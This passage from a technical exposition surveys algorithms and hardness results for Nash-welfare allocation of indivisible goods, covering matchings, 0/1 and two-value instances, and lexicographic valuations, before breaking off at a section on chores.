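The reductions from PARTITION and 3-PARTITION produce hard instances because each agent holds several goods whose values must add up to a target. If every agent gets a single good, there are no sums to match, and a fast algorithm finds the optimum.

### One good each

Suppose there are $n$ goods and $n$ agents, and every agent values every good above zero. The Nash product is positive only if every agent gets something, so the optimum gives each agent exactly one good. The logarithm of the product is then the sum of $\ln v_i(g)$ over all agents, where $g$ is the good that agent $i$ gets. Maximizing this sum is a *maximum-weight matching* problem, in which $\ln v_i(g)$ is the weight of pairing agent $i$ with good $g$. Aleksandrov solves it with the Hungarian method, which takes on the order of $n^3$ steps. For 50 agents and 50 goods,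 that is about 125,000 steps, while there are about $3\times10^{64}$ ways to pair them.

Suppose Cara joins Ann and Bob in dividing the piano, the desk and the lamp.

| | Piano | Desk | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 4 | **2** |
| Bob | **6** | 3 | 1 |
| Cara | 8 | **5** | 1 |

The best of the six pairings gives Ann the lamp, Bob the piano and Cara the desk, for a product of 60. Ann values the piano more than anyone else does, but if she gets it, the product is at most 50.

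The Hungarian method uses prices, much like the market algorithms for approximation. Every good starts at a price of 1, and each agent wants the goods that give them the most value per unit of price. Whenever a group of agents wants fewer goods than it has members, the method raises the prices of those goods by a common factor until someone in the group also wants another good.

1. At first, all three want only the piano. Its price rises to 1.6, where Cara likes the desk just as much, because $8/1.6=5/1$.
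2. Ann and Bob still want only the piano. Its price rises to 2, where Bob likes the desk just as much. Cara now wants only the desk.
3. All three now want only the piano or the desk. Both prices rise by a factor of 2.5, to 5 and 2.5, where Ann likes the lamp just as much as the piano.

Now Ann can take the lamp, Bob the piano and Cara the desk, and each has a good with the best value per unit of price. These ratios are 2 for Ann, 1.2 for Bob and 2 for Cara. In any pairing, each agent's utility is at most their best ratio times the price of the good they get, so the product is at most $(2\times1.2\times2)\times(5\times2.5\times1)=60$. This pairing reaches 60, so it is optimal.

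Comparing two sums of logarithms is the same as comparing two products of whole numbers, so the method can run without rounding error. If there are fewer goods than agents, dummy goods can make up the difference. Every pairing uses all the dummies, so they don't affect which pairing is best. The method also handles $n$ bads and $n$ agents who must each do one, if it looks for the smallest sum instead of the largest.

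### Zero values

According to Aleksandrov's more general theorem, the method finds a Nash-optimal allocation in $O(n^3)$ time whenever there are at most as many goods as agents, even if agents value some goods at zero. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the proof assigns a weight of 0 when an agent values a good at zero. But 0 is the logarithm of 1, so the algorithm treats the good as if the agent valued it at 1.

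Suppose Ann values a desk at 8 and a lamp at 1, while Bob values the desk at 1 and the lamp at 0. Giving Ann the desk and Bob the lamp has total weight $\ln 8+0\approx2.08$, while the reverse has total weight $\ln1+\ln1=0$. The algorithm therefore picks the first pairing, even though its product of values is 0 and the second pairing's is 1.

The error also makes the answer depend on the units. If Ann and Bob multiply all their values by ten, the weights become $\ln 80$ and $\ln 100$, and the algorithm finds the right pairing.

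The repair is to add a large constant $C$ to the weight of every pair with a positive value. For whole-number values, any $C$ above $n\ln v_{\max}$ is enough, where $v_{\max}$ is the largest value. A matching with more positive pairs then always has a greater weight than one with fewer, and among matchings with equally many, the one with the largest product has the greatest weight. In the example, $C=5$ gives the first pairing a weight of 7.08 and the second a weight of 10.

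*Approximating Nash Social Welfare by Matching and Local Search* (2022) instead leaves out any pair of an agent and a good that is worth nothing to that agent. It concludes that if no matching covers every agent, no allocation has a positive product.

### When some goods have too few takers

The theorem is still false with the repaired algorithm. Suppose we add three agents who value nothing to the example where Ann and Bob both value the goods at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2, so there are five goods and five agents. The repaired matching gives Ann and Bob one good each, for a product of 20, and gives the other three goods to the agents who don't value them.

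Under the two-stage rule of Caragiannis and colleagues, which Aleksandrov also uses, the largest set of agents who can all have positive utility is Ann and Bob. The rule then divides all five goods to maximize the product of their utilities, which gives 64. The matching is also not Pareto efficient, contrary to the theorem.

Any PARTITION problem with $m$ numbers can be turned into an allocation problem with $m$ goods and two agents. Adding $m-2$ agents who value nothing brings the number of agents to $m$, so finding a Nash-optimal allocation is NP-hard even when there are as many goods as agents.

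The extra agents may still value some of the goods. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX*, explain the two-stage rule with three agents and three goods. The first two agents value only the first good, and the third agent values the other two goods at 1 each. Every good is wanted by some agent, and every agent wants some good. But only one of the first two agents can get the first good, so the rule leaves the other with nothing it values and gives the third agent both remaining goods.

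The method works when every good can be matched to a different agent who values it. Then $m$ agents can have positive utility at once, and no more can, because each needs at least one good. Every allocation that reaches this number gives each of the $m$ agents exactly one good, so the best matching is a Nash optimum.

If we ignore goods that nobody values, this condition is also necessary. Suppose that at most $r$ agents can have positive utility at once, that $r$ is less than $m$, and that each of these $r$ agents holds one good they value. Some good is left over, and some agent values it. That agent must be among the $r$, since otherwise $r+1$ agents could have positive utility. Giving that agent the leftover good raises the product, so no allocation with one good each is optimal. An ordinary matching algorithm can check the condition quickly without using the sizes of the values.

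### A few more goods than agents

With one more good than agents, finding the best matching and then giving the extra good to whoever gains most from it does not always produce the optimum. Some approximation algorithms start with this matching, including the one in *A constant factor approximation for Nash social welfare with subadditive valuations* (2023). In the best matching, no agent values a leftover good more than the good they already have, because otherwise swapping the two would raise the product.

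But the optimum does not always contain the best matching. Suppose Ann values a car at 6, a bicycle at 4 and a tent at 0, while Bob values them at 10, 6 and 5. The best matching gives Ann the bicycle and Bob the car, for a product of 40. Giving Bob the tent as well raises the product to 60. The optimum gives Ann the car and Bob the bicycle and the tent, for a product of 66.

An exact algorithm can instead try every way of forming the bundles of more than one good. Suppose there are $n+c$ goods and all $n$ agents can have positive utility at once. In an optimal allocation every agent holds at least one good, which leaves $c$ others, so at most $c$ agents hold more than one. If $k$ agents do, they hold $c+k \le 2c$ goods between them, and everyone else holds a single good.

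The algorithm tries every way to form such bundles. Each time, it treats each bundle as one good and finds the best matching of agents to bundles. For the car, the bicycle and the tent, it computes three matchings.

| Bundled together | Left single | Best matching | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, bicycle | Tent | Ann gets the bundle | 50 |
| Car, tent | Bicycle | Bob gets the bundle | 60 |
| Bicycle, tent | Car | Bob gets the bundle | **66** |

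The number of ways to form the bundles grows like $m^{2c}$, so the running time is polynomial for every fixed $c$. With 50 agents and 51 goods, the algorithm needs 1,275 matchings, which take a fraction of a second. With 52 goods it needs 834,275 matchings, or about $10^{11}$ steps in total, which take under two minutes at a billion steps a second. The method is impractical for the four brothers with thirty pieces of furniture, because there $c=26$.

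If not every agent can have positive utility, the algorithm first picks a largest set of agents who all can at once, as the two-stage rule requires, and then considers only those agents. The difficulty therefore depends on $c$, the number of goods minus the size $r$ of this set. In the example with three indifferent agents, there are as many goods as agents, but $r=2$, so $c=3$. Copies of an item count separately, so the method does not help with the hard instances that Nguyen and Elbassioni built from many copies of three item types.

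### Agents who each want at most two goods

There can also be few goods from each agent's point of view, even if there are many in total. For example, each employee might want only the two parking spaces nearest their office. Garg and colleagues proved that if every agent values at most two goods, an algorithm can find the exact Nash optimum in polynomial time. Valuations need not be additive, as long as an extra good never lowers an agent's utility, so the result covers a left and a right shoe that are worth more together than apart.

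Assume that everyone can have positive utility at once. The algorithm first makes the choices that are forced or simple, and repeats them until none remain:

- A good that only one agent wants goes to that agent.
- An agent with nothing yet, for whom only one wanted good remains, gets that good.
- If two agents with nothing yet want the same two goods, each must get one, so the algorithm compares the two ways of doing this.

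After this, each agent who still has nothing wants exactly two of the remaining goods, and no two of these agents want the same pair. Each agent who already has a good wants at most one more.

Suppose Ann values a piano at 4 and a desk at 4. Bob values the desk at 3, a chair at 2 and the two together at 9. Cara values the chair at 3 and a lamp at 3. Only Ann wants the piano and only Cara wants the lamp, so each gets that item. The algorithm then builds a graph whose nodes are the remaining agents and goods. Each link represents something one agent could receive.

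| Link | Meaning | Factor in the product |
|---|---|---|
| Bob–desk | Bob gets the desk | 3 |
| Bob–chair | Bob gets the chair | 2 |
| Desk–chair | Bob gets both | 9 |
| Ann–desk | Ann's utility rises from 4 to 8 | 2 |
| Cara–chair | Cara's utility rises from 3 to 6 | 2 |

The weight of a link is the logarithm of its factor. Bob's three links form a triangle, and each has a large constant added to its weight so that the best matching cannot leave him with nothing. Because a matching never uses two links that share a node, it can use only one link of the triangle and can't give the same good to two people.

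The link between the desk and the chair uses both goods, so the matching can represent a bundle of two. The best matching here is this link alone, with a factor of 9 and a utility product of $4\times9\times3=108$. Giving Bob the desk and Cara the chair has a factor of 6 and a product of 72. If Bob valued the set at only $3+2=5$, this second allocation would be the best one.

The Hungarian method works only on bipartite graphs, so it does not apply here. Jack Edmonds's 1965 algorithm finds a maximum-weight matching in any graph in polynomial time. If entitlements are unequal, the algorithm multiplies each agent's logarithms by their entitlement.

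The weights in the paper need a correction because, for an agent who already has a good, they use the logarithm of the agent's utility with both goods instead of the logarithm of the gain. With the paper's weights, the links Ann–desk and Cara–chair would have factors of 8 and 6. An agent who gets no second good would add nothing to the total, as if their utility were 1, which is the same mistake as the zero weights in Aleksandrov's proof. In the example, giving Bob the desk and Cara the chair would score 18 and giving Bob the set would score 9, so the algorithm would miss the optimum.

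Using the gain, as in the table, fixes this. If an agent's first good is worthless on its own, like a single shoe, there is no utility to measure a gain from, so that agent's link should have the logarithm of the full utility plus the large constant.

### Three goods each are enough for hardness

When agents can value three goods, the problem is NP-hard, even with additive valuations and equal entitlements. For this result, Garg and colleagues cite Amanatidis and colleagues, who set out to show that the problem is hard with few distinct values but used a construction in which every agent values exactly three goods.

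The reduction is from a version of 3-SAT. The formula has $m$ clauses of three literals each (a literal is a variable or its negation), and at least one literal in each clause must be true. Each of the $n$ variables appears exactly twice unnegated and twice negated. There are two agents for each variable, "true" and "false", and one agent for each literal in each clause. The goods are as follows, where $a$ is a large number.

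| Good | Number | Who values it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | one per variable | both of the variable's agents, at $a$ |
| Literal good | one per appearance of a variable | the "true" agent if the appearance is plain and the "false" agent if it is negated, and the clause agent for that appearance, all at 1 |
| Prize | two per clause | the clause's three agents, at $a$ |

The agent who gets a variable's switch determines its value. If the "true" agent gets it, the variable is true, and that agent can give up its two literal goods while the "false" agent keeps its own two and has a utility of 2. In each clause, two agents take the prizes and the third needs its literal good, which is available if the literal is true. If all three literals are false, the third agent has to take a literal good from an agent who would otherwise keep two, lowering that agent's utility from 2 to 1.

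If the formula is satisfiable, the Nash product can reach $2^na^{n+2m}$. Otherwise, at least one agent's utility is halved. Spare literal goods can partly offset this by raising prize winners' utilities from $a$ to $a+1$, but that multiplies the product by at most $(1+1/a)^{2m}$. Amanatidis and colleagues choose $a$ large enough to keep this factor below 2, which requires $a$ to be almost three times the number of clauses. The product can then reach $2^na^{n+2m}$ exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

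This proves NP-hardness but not APX-hardness, since halving one agent's utility barely changes the geometric mean when there are many agents. An earlier version of the paper by Garg and colleagues made the stronger claim that guaranteeing a factor better than 1.001 is NP-hard when agents value three goods.

The proof reduced from *3-dimensional matching*, which asks for as many triples as possible from a given list, with no two sharing an element. It used instances in which every element appears in exactly two triples. Chlebík and Chlebíková had shown in *Complexity of approximating bounded variants of optimization problems* (2006) that even for such instances it is NP-hard to approximate the largest matching within a factor of 95/94. The proof instead needed it to be hard to tell instances with a *perfect* matching, which covers every element, from those whose largest matching falls well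 short of that.

That problem is easy. Each element is in two triples, and a perfect matching must contain exactly one of them. Choosing a triple therefore rules out its neighbours, which forces their other neighbours into the matching, and so on. The final version and the published abstract claim only NP-hardness.

A small change to the reduction of Amanatidis and colleagues nevertheless gives the stronger result. Piotr Berman, Marek Karpinski and Alex Scott proved that, for formulas of this kind, it is NP-hard to distinguish those in which almost all clauses can hold at once from those in which at least a fixed fraction $\delta$ of the clauses fail under every assignment. Each failing clause halves one agent's utility, so in the second case the product falls by a factor of at least $2^{\delta m}$.

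With $a$ fixed at $4/\delta$, the spare literal goods can recover a factor of at most $(1+1/a)^{2m}$, which is below $e^{\delta m/2}$, or about $1.65^{\delta m}$. There are 4.5 agents per clause, so the Nash welfare still falls by a constant factor. The problem is therefore APX-hard even when every agent values only three goods, though the constant is very close to 1.

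## Which restrictions on the values make the optimum easy?

Limiting the number of goods that each agent wants does not make the optimum easy to find if the limit is three or more. Limiting the values themselves makes the problem easy in some cases. A polynomial-time algorithm finds the optimum if every good is worth 0 or 1 to each agent, or if every good is worth 2 or 3. The problem is NP-hard if every good is worth 3 or 4, and for any choice of three values. When all agents agree on the values, the problem is easy for any fixed number of distinct values, so this hardness comes from disagreement about which goods are worth more.

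### Values of 0 and 1

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara are dividing six weekly slots on a tennis court. Ann can use only slots 1 to 4, Bob only 3 to 5, and Cara only 5 and 6. Each person's utility is the number of usable slots they receive.

In 2018, Barman and colleagues gave a simple exact algorithm for such valuations. It starts from any allocation that gives each good to someone who wants it, then looks for a chain of agents in which each wants a good that the next one holds and the last has at least two more goods than the first. Each agent after the first passes the wanted good to the agent before them, so the first agent gains a good, the last loses one, and the others keep the same number. Because the gap between the first and last was at least two, this raises the product.

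| Step | Ann | Bob | Cara | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Bob takes slot 4 from Ann | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Cara takes slot 5 from Bob, who takes slot 3 from Ann | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | **8** |

After the first transfer, no other single transfer helps. Ann has two more slots than Cara, but Cara can't use any of Ann's, so Ann has to give a slot to Bob and Bob has to give one of his to Cara.

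Each round lowers the sum of the squared utilities by at least 2. That sum starts at no more than $m^2$, so there are at most $m^2/2$ rounds, and each round needs only a graph search.

When no such chain remains, the allocation is optimal. The proof compares the final allocation with the optimal one that differs from it in the fewest goods. If the two differ, the goods that changed hands form closed loops or chains. Loops can be undone without changing the product. Each chain runs from an agent $j$ who has more goods in the final allocation to an agent $i$ who has more in the optimal one. Since the algorithm stopped, $j$ has at most one good more than $i$ in the final allocation, and therefore fewer than $i$ in the optimal one. Passing one good back along the chain, from $i$ to $j$, then doesn't lower the optimal product, but it brings the two allocations closer together, which contradicts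 the choice of the closest optimal allocation.

Andreas Darmann and Joachim Schauer had already published a polynomial-time algorithm for this case in 2015. Daniel Halpern and colleagues later proved that when all values are 0 or 1, the Nash-optimal allocations are exactly the leximin ones. With a suitable tie-breaking rule, no agent can gain by misreporting which goods they want.

The result extends beyond additive valuations. Suppose Bob can play only once a day, so a second slot on the same day is worth nothing to him. Each extra slot still adds either 0 or 1 to his utility, and it never adds more when he already has other slots. Such valuations are called *matroid-rank* valuations. Moshe Babaioff, Tomer Ezra and Uriel Feige showed that, for these valuations, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a Nash-optimal allocation that also maximises the sum of utilities. Viswanathan and Yair Zick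 extended the result to agents with unequal entitlements.

### Two positive values

Suppose every agent values each good at either 1 (*light*) or $p/q$ (*heavy*), where $p>q$ and the fraction is in lowest terms. The ratio is the same for everyone, but agents may disagree about which goods are heavy. Amanatidis and colleagues proved that every Nash optimum is then EFX, which can fail when there are three values. They left open how hard the optimum is to compute.

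For 2-value instances, the complexity depends only on the denominator $q$. In *Maximizing Nash Social Welfare in 2-Value Instances*, Akrami, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2021) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for $q=1$ and proved NP-hardness for $q\ge3$. The journal version, *Maximizing Nash Social Welfare in 2-Value Instances: Delineating Tractability*, added a polynomial-time algorithm for $q=2$.

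When $q=1$, a heavy good is worth a whole number $p$ of light ones, and the algorithm has three phases.

1. It allocates every good that somebody considers heavy to an agent who does, using the chains from the 0/1 case to spread these goods as evenly as possible.
2. It gives the remaining goods, which are light for everyone, one at a time to whoever is poorest.
3. It moves a heavy good from the richest agent to the poorest, for whom it is light, as long as this raises the product.

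If the richest agent has utility $U$ and the poorest has utility $u$, a move in the third phase changes the product of their utilities by $(U-p)(u+1)-Uu=U-p(u+1)$. The algorithm therefore stops when $U\le p(u+1)$.

Suppose a heavy good is worth 2. Goods 1 to 7 are heavy for Ann, goods 6 and 7 are heavy for Cara, no good is heavy for Bob, and good 8 is light for everyone.

| Step | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Cara's utility | Product |
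|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets goods 1 to 5, Cara gets 6 and 7 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Bob gets good 8 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 40 |
| Ann gives Bob a good | 8 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| Ann gives Bob another good | 6 | 3 | 4 | **72** |

A third transfer would give everyone 4, for a product of 64.

Some optimal allocation spreads the heavy goods as evenly as possible, because one heavy good is worth exactly $p$ light ones. Suppose an optimal allocation gives agent $i$ at least two more heavy goods than agent $j$, and a chain leads from $i$ to $j$. Then $i$'s utility exceeds $j$'s by at most $p$, since otherwise passing a heavy good along the chain would raise the product. So $j$ must hold at least $p$ light goods. If $i$ passes one heavy good along the chain and takes $p$ light goods from $j$ in return, nobody's utility changes. Repeating this exchange gives an optimum with the heavy goods spread as evenly as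 possible. All that remains is to decide how many goods should go to agents who consider them light, which the third phase does by converting one good at a time.

### Why halves are harder, and thirds too hard

If a heavy good is worth 3/2 and a light good is worth 1, no whole number of light goods has the same value as one heavy good. Suppose Ann and Bob both assign these values to two heavy goods and two light ones. Splitting each kind evenly gives both of them 2.5, for a product of 6.25, while giving one person both heavy goods and the other both light goods yields 3 and 2, for a product of 6. Adding a third light good reverses the better choice. Giving one person both heavy goods and the other all three light goods yields 3 and 3, for a product of 9, while splitting the heavy goods yields 3.5 and 2.5, for a product of 8.75.

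For $q=2$, the algorithm of Akrami and colleagues first makes simple improvements until every agent whose utility exceeds the minimum $x$ by more than 1 holds only heavy goods. The bundles of these agents need no further change. Everybody else has $x$, $x+\frac12$ or $x+1$, and since

$$\left(x+\tfrac12\right)^2=x(x+1)+\tfrac14,$$

the product is largest when as many agents as possible have $x+\frac12$.

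Each heavy good is worth a whole number plus one half, so whether an agent ends up with the middle value depends on whether they hold an odd or an even number of heavy goods. The algorithm must decide whether the heavy goods can be shared so that certain agents get an odd number and the others an even number, each up to some limit. This is a matching problem with parity constraints, and William Tutte showed in the 1950s how to turn such problems into ordinary matching. The algorithm solves one such problem for every pair of agents who might move to the middle value. It then converts one of the richest agent's heavy goods into a light one, optimises again, and finally keeps the best allocation it has found.

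Each conversion provably takes $O(n^4m^{3/2})$ time, and there are at most $m$ conversions. Ignoring constants, that comes to about $1.7\times10^{12}$ steps for 50 agents and 150 goods, or about half an hour at a billion steps a second. Akrami and colleagues conjecture that the bound can be improved.

With $q=3$, the same kind of exchange involves three heavy goods at once, which is enough to encode 3-dimensional matching. The input to that problem is a list of $m$ triples over three sets of $n$ elements each, and the question is whether $n$ of the triples cover every element exactly once. For the values 3 and 4, the reduction creates an agent for each triple and a good for each element. Each element's good is worth 4 to the agents whose triples contain that element and 3 to all others. The reduction also creates $4(m-n)$ filler goods, worth 3 to everyone.

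If a perfect matching exists, each agent whose triple is in it can take that triple's three elements, and every other agent can take four fillers, which gives everyone a utility of 12. No allocation can do better, because the total value is at most $3n\times4+4(m-n)\times3=12m$, an average of 12 per agent. The Nash welfare therefore reaches 12 only if everyone has exactly 12. Only three 4s or four 3s add up to 12, so each agent gets either all three elements of their triple or none of them. The triples of the agents who get all three then form a perfect matching.

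The same proof works for any larger $q$, with groups of $q$ elements in place of triples. With $q=2$, it would only encode the problem of pairing elements from two sets, which matching algorithms solve quickly.

### How close the simple algorithm comes

The three-phase algorithm also runs when $p/q$ is not a whole number, and Akrami and colleagues proved that it then has an approximation factor of at most

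$$\frac{24}{29}\,e^{110/493}<1.0345.$$

It therefore always reaches more than 96% of the optimum. An earlier algorithm by Jugal Garg and Aniket Murhekar had a factor of 1.061.

The proof shows that the algorithm's allocation and some optimal allocation can differ only within a group of agents whose combined utility is the same in both. Within this group, the utilities under the algorithm's allocation differ by at most the value of one light good. If the group's average utility is below the value of two light goods, the algorithm's allocation is optimal, so the worst case is an average of exactly two light goods. The worst known instance is the one above with two heavy goods and three light ones. The algorithm splits the heavy goods and loses a factor of $6/\sqrt{35}\approx1.014$, so its true approximation factor lies between 1.014 and 1.0345.

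For the values 4 and 5, they also proved that guaranteeing a factor below 1.000015 is NP-hard. The reduction is the one above, but with groups of four elements, so that each agent aims for a utility of 20, either from four heavy goods or from five light ones. Elad Hazan, Shmuel Safra and Oded Schwartz had shown that it is NP-hard to tell instances with an almost perfect matching from those in which every matching misses about one element in 54. In the second case, the best possible outcome is that one agent in 162 gets 21, one in 162 gets 19 and the rest get 20. Each such pair has a product of 399 instead of 400, and the loss in Nash welfare is

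$$\left(\tfrac{400}{399}\right)^{1/162}\approx1.000015.$$

*On the Hardness of Fair Allocation under Ternary Valuations* proved APX-hardness for $q=3$, the last open case. So with two values, the problem either has an exact polynomial-time algorithm or has no PTAS unless P = NP.

### Three values

The same paper proves that the problem is APX-hard for any three distinct non-negative values $a<b<c$. Previous proofs needed the values 0, 1 and some large number, so it had been unclear whether the problem was easy with the values 0, 1 and 2.

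If $c$ is more than twice $b$, the proof reduces from Vertex Cover, as Lee's does, but uses only three values. For the values 0, 1 and 3, the starting problem is whether $k$ nodes can cover all the links in a network with three links at each node. Each node becomes an agent. There are $k$ tokens, worth 3 to everyone, and one good for each link, worth 1 to the agents at its two ends. An agent can reach a utility of 3 with either a token or the goods for all three of its links.

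If the tokens go to the nodes of a cover, no two agents without a token want the same link good, so they all reach a value of 3. The link goods whose ends both have tokens are left over and go to extra agents. Each extra agent has two private goods worth 1 each and values any link good at 1, so one link good brings it to 3 as well.

The total value is at most 3 per agent, so the Nash welfare can reach 3 only if every agent has exactly 3. If no $k$ nodes cover all the links, two agents without tokens compete for the same link good. One of them gets less than 3, and the surplus can at best raise another agent from 3 to 4, which reduces the product of their values from 9 to 8. If the networks are chosen so that any $k$ nodes miss a fixed fraction of the links, this loss is a constant factor. The proof shows that guaranteeing a factor below 1.00013 is NP-hard for these values, compared with Lee's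 constant of 1.00008.

If $c$ is at most $2b$, the proof uses the same version of 3-SAT as the reduction of Amanatidis and colleagues for agents who value three goods. That reduction needed a large value for its switches and prizes, and the new one replaces the prizes with private goods. For the values 0, 1 and 2, each clause's agent owns a good worth 1 and needs a literal good to reach 2. If the clause is false, its literal goods are in use elsewhere and the agent stays at 1. The leftover literal good raises another agent from 2 to 3. Each false clause lowers the product of these two agents' values from 4 to 3, and the resulting constant is 1.00004.

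These constants are far below the general hardness bound, but instances with three values can be much harder to approximate. Akrami and colleagues note that the earlier bound of $\sqrt{8/7}\approx1.069$ holds even for instances with only three values, one of which is zero.

### Goods that outweigh everything below them

PARTITION is hard because many different combinations of goods have nearly the same total. This cannot happen if each good is worth more than all lower-ranked goods together, as with 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Such valuations are called *lexicographic*, because an agent can compare two bundles by looking only at the most valuable good that is in one but not the other. Aggarwal and colleagues studied whether lexicographic valuations make the Nash optimum easy to compute.

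If all agents have the same lexicographic values, the optimum is easy to find. The $n-1$ best goods go to different agents, and the last agent gets the rest. With three agents and the five goods above, the utilities are 16, 8 and 7. To see why this is optimal, suppose an agent holds two or more goods and has higher utility than another agent. The first agent's best good alone is worth more than the other's whole bundle, so the first agent can give the other their worst good and still have higher utility. This transfer raises the product. In an optimal allocation, therefore, only the agent with the lowest utility can hold more than one good.

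The numbers start to matter when agents share a ranking but not the values. Suppose Ann and Bob value four goods as follows.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | 40 | 20 | 19 |
| Bob | 130 | 100 | 19 | 10 |

Ann should get good 1 and Bob good 2, which gives each a utility of 100. Good 3 would then raise Ann's utility by 20% and Bob's by 19%. If Ann gets good 3 because her gain is larger, she should also get good 4, and the product of their utilities is $139\times100=13{,}900$. But the optimum gives good 3 to Bob and good 4 to Ann, for a product of $119\times119=14{,}161$.

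The exact algorithm of Aggarwal and colleagues goes through the goods from best to worst and tries several recipients for each, but it skips choices that can't be optimal. Suppose Ann holds bundle $A$, Bob holds $B$, the next good is $g$, and $Y$ is the set of goods after it. Ann *dominates* Bob for $g$ if

$$\frac{v_B(g)}{v_B(B)}<\frac{v_A(g)}{v_A(A)+v_A(Y)}.$$

The left side is Bob's relative gain from $g$ if he gets nothing later, when $g$ helps him most. The right side is Ann's relative gain from $g$ if she also gets everything that follows, when $g$ helps her least. If Ann's gain is still larger, giving $g$ to Bob is a mistake however the rest is divided, so the algorithm drops that branch.

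In the example, whoever gets good 1 is dominated for good 2. If Bob gets good 1, he is also dominated for goods 3 and 4, and the product is $130\times79=10{,}270$. If Ann gets good 1, neither agent dominates the other for good 3. Ann's gain from it might be as low as $20/119$ and Bob's as low as $19/110$, both about 17%. The algorithm tries giving good 3 to each of them, and in either case Ann then dominates Bob for good 4. The algorithm therefore examines three of the sixteen complete allocations.

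The number of branches does not grow exponentially, even when two choices survive for each good, because a choice made in one branch rules out choices in its sibling. Suppose the algorithm gives some good to Ann in one branch and to Bob in the other. Then no later good $e$ can go to Ann in the first branch and also to Bob in the second. Ann values the disputed good more than all later goods combined, so her utility in the first branch is higher than any she could reach in the second. The same holds for Bob with the branches swapped. If Ann were not dominated for $e$ in the first branch and Bob were not dominated for $e$ in the second, combining these two conditions with the two utility inequalities would make Ann's relative gain from $e$ smaller than itself, which is impossible.

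This limits the algorithm to $(m+1)^{n(n-1)/2}$ complete allocations. For two agents and thirty goods, that is at most 31 out of about a billion possible allocations. For the four brothers, it is about 890 million out of $10^{18}$. The running time is therefore polynomial for any fixed number of agents who share a ranking.

### Many agents with large gaps

When the number of agents can grow, the problem is NP-hard even if all agents rank the goods in the same order. Aggarwal and colleagues reduce from perfect 3-dimensional matching, again with an agent for each triple. All but $n$ of the agents take very valuable filler goods and nothing else, and the other $n$ agents share the $3n$ elements. Values fall by a factor of about 10 from one rank to the next, but each agent values the elements of their own triple at three times the usual value for that rank, which isn't enough to change the ranking.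 The Nash welfare reaches its target only if each of the $n$ agents gets the three elements of their own triple.

A wrong answer may reduce the product only slightly. The elements of the first set dominate the product, and it is easy to give each of them to an agent who wants it. The hard part is matching the other two sets at the same time, and their elements change an agent's utility by a fraction of at most about $10^{-9n}$.

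This is why near-optimal allocations remain easy to find. When agents share a ranking, the total value of the remaining goods at least halves with each good the algorithm allocates. To get within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, it therefore needs to consider only the best $n+\ell$ goods, where $\ell$ grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This approximation scheme takes $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}\cdot(n^3+nm)$ steps. The exponents on $n$ and $m$ don't grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, unlike in the schemes for identical valuations.

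When agents can rank the goods differently, no such scheme exists unless P equals NP. Aggarwal and colleagues consider *doubling* valuations, in which each good is worth at least twice the next one in the agent's own ranking. For a fixed number of agents, an exact polynomial-time algorithm still works. It tries every choice of a best good for each agent, then applies a similar pruning rule. When the number of agents is not fixed, guaranteeing 0.9996 of the optimum is NP-hard, by a reduction from 4-dimensional matching. Darmann and Schauer had already proved that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard when each agent's values are consecutive powers of 2.

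For general lexicographic valuations, the best matching, which gives each agent one good, achieves at least half of the optimum. This is because each agent's best good in the optimal allocation is worth more than half of their bundle, and these goods form a matching. Aggarwal and colleagues improve the guarantee to $1/\sqrt2-\varepsilon$, or about 70.7%, by rounding the configuration LP with Feng and Li's method. For general additive valuations, that method guarantees about 69.2%, which Viswanathan later improved by about $10^{-80}$, by his own estimate.

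The rounding loses less because an agent's lower-ranked goods can never add up to more than their best one. Suppose the LP gives Ann a house with probability 1/2, and a car and a boat with probability 1/2. She values the house far more than the other two, and the car barely more than the boat. After rounding, she may instead get the house and the boat with probability 1/2, and the car alone with probability 1/2. Adding the boat to the house hardly matters, but taking it away from the car nearly halves her utility. The average logarithm falls by about $\frac12\ln2$, so the geometric mean falls by a factor of about $\sqrt2$. For additive valuations in general, the loss can reach $e^{1/e}\approx1.445$, because many small goods can together be worth far more than any one of them. With large gaps, $\sqrt2\approx1.414$ is the worst case. The proof divides copies of an agent into groups of at most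 three and shows that no group's geometric mean falls by more than this factor.

The result also holds for unequal entitlements, where the LP's integrality gap is exactly $\sqrt2$ for lexicographic valuations. A better guarantee for that case would need a stronger relaxation.

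## What should be multiplied when the items are bads?

For goods, the product of utilities rises when somebody gains or when a fixed total is spread more evenly. Bads have negative utilities, and there are four natural options. A rule can maximise the product of these utilities, maximise the product of the agents' costs, minimise the product of costs, or minimise it only among allocations in which everyone does some work. Each option fails on a small example. If all agents agree on the costs, however, maximising the product of costs works as well as the Nash product does for goods.

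Unless stated otherwise, every bad below costs every agent something, and there are at least as many bads as agents.

### Multiplying negative numbers

Suppose some flatmates must share four chores, and all of them assign utility −2 to the same chore and −1 to each of the other three. With two flatmates, the product of their utilities equals the product of their disutilities, because the minus signs cancel. It is largest when the disutilities are 2 and 3, the most even split.

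With a third flatmate, the product is negative whenever all three work. The largest possible product is therefore zero, and every allocation that leaves somebody idle reaches it, including the one where a single person does everything. Aleksandrov used these four chores to show that the optimum need not be EFX. None of the optimal allocations is even EF1, because somebody has at least two chores and would still envy an idle flatmate after dropping one. With a fourth flatmate, the optimum gives everyone one chore.

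Maximising the product of utilities maximises the product of costs when the number of agents is even and minimises it when the number is odd, so adding or removing one agent reverses the objective. Aziz, Caragiannis and Igarashi (2018) rejected the product of utilities for this reason in *Fair allocation of combinations of indivisible goods and chores*.

The signs also cause a problem for two agents if an item can be a good for one and a bad for the other. In an example by Aleksandrov and Walsh, Ann values three items at 2, −4 and 1, and Bob values them at −4, 2 and 1. If each gets the item they like and one also gets the third, their utilities are 2 and 3, for a product of 6. If each gets the item they dislike instead, their utilities are −4 and −3, for a product of 12, so the rule chooses this outcome.

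### Maximising the cost product

Multiplying costs instead of utilities removes the negative signs, but we must still decide whether to maximize or minimize the product. Suppose Ann and Bob share three chores with the following costs.

| | Dishes | Laundry | Bathroom |
|---|---|---|---|
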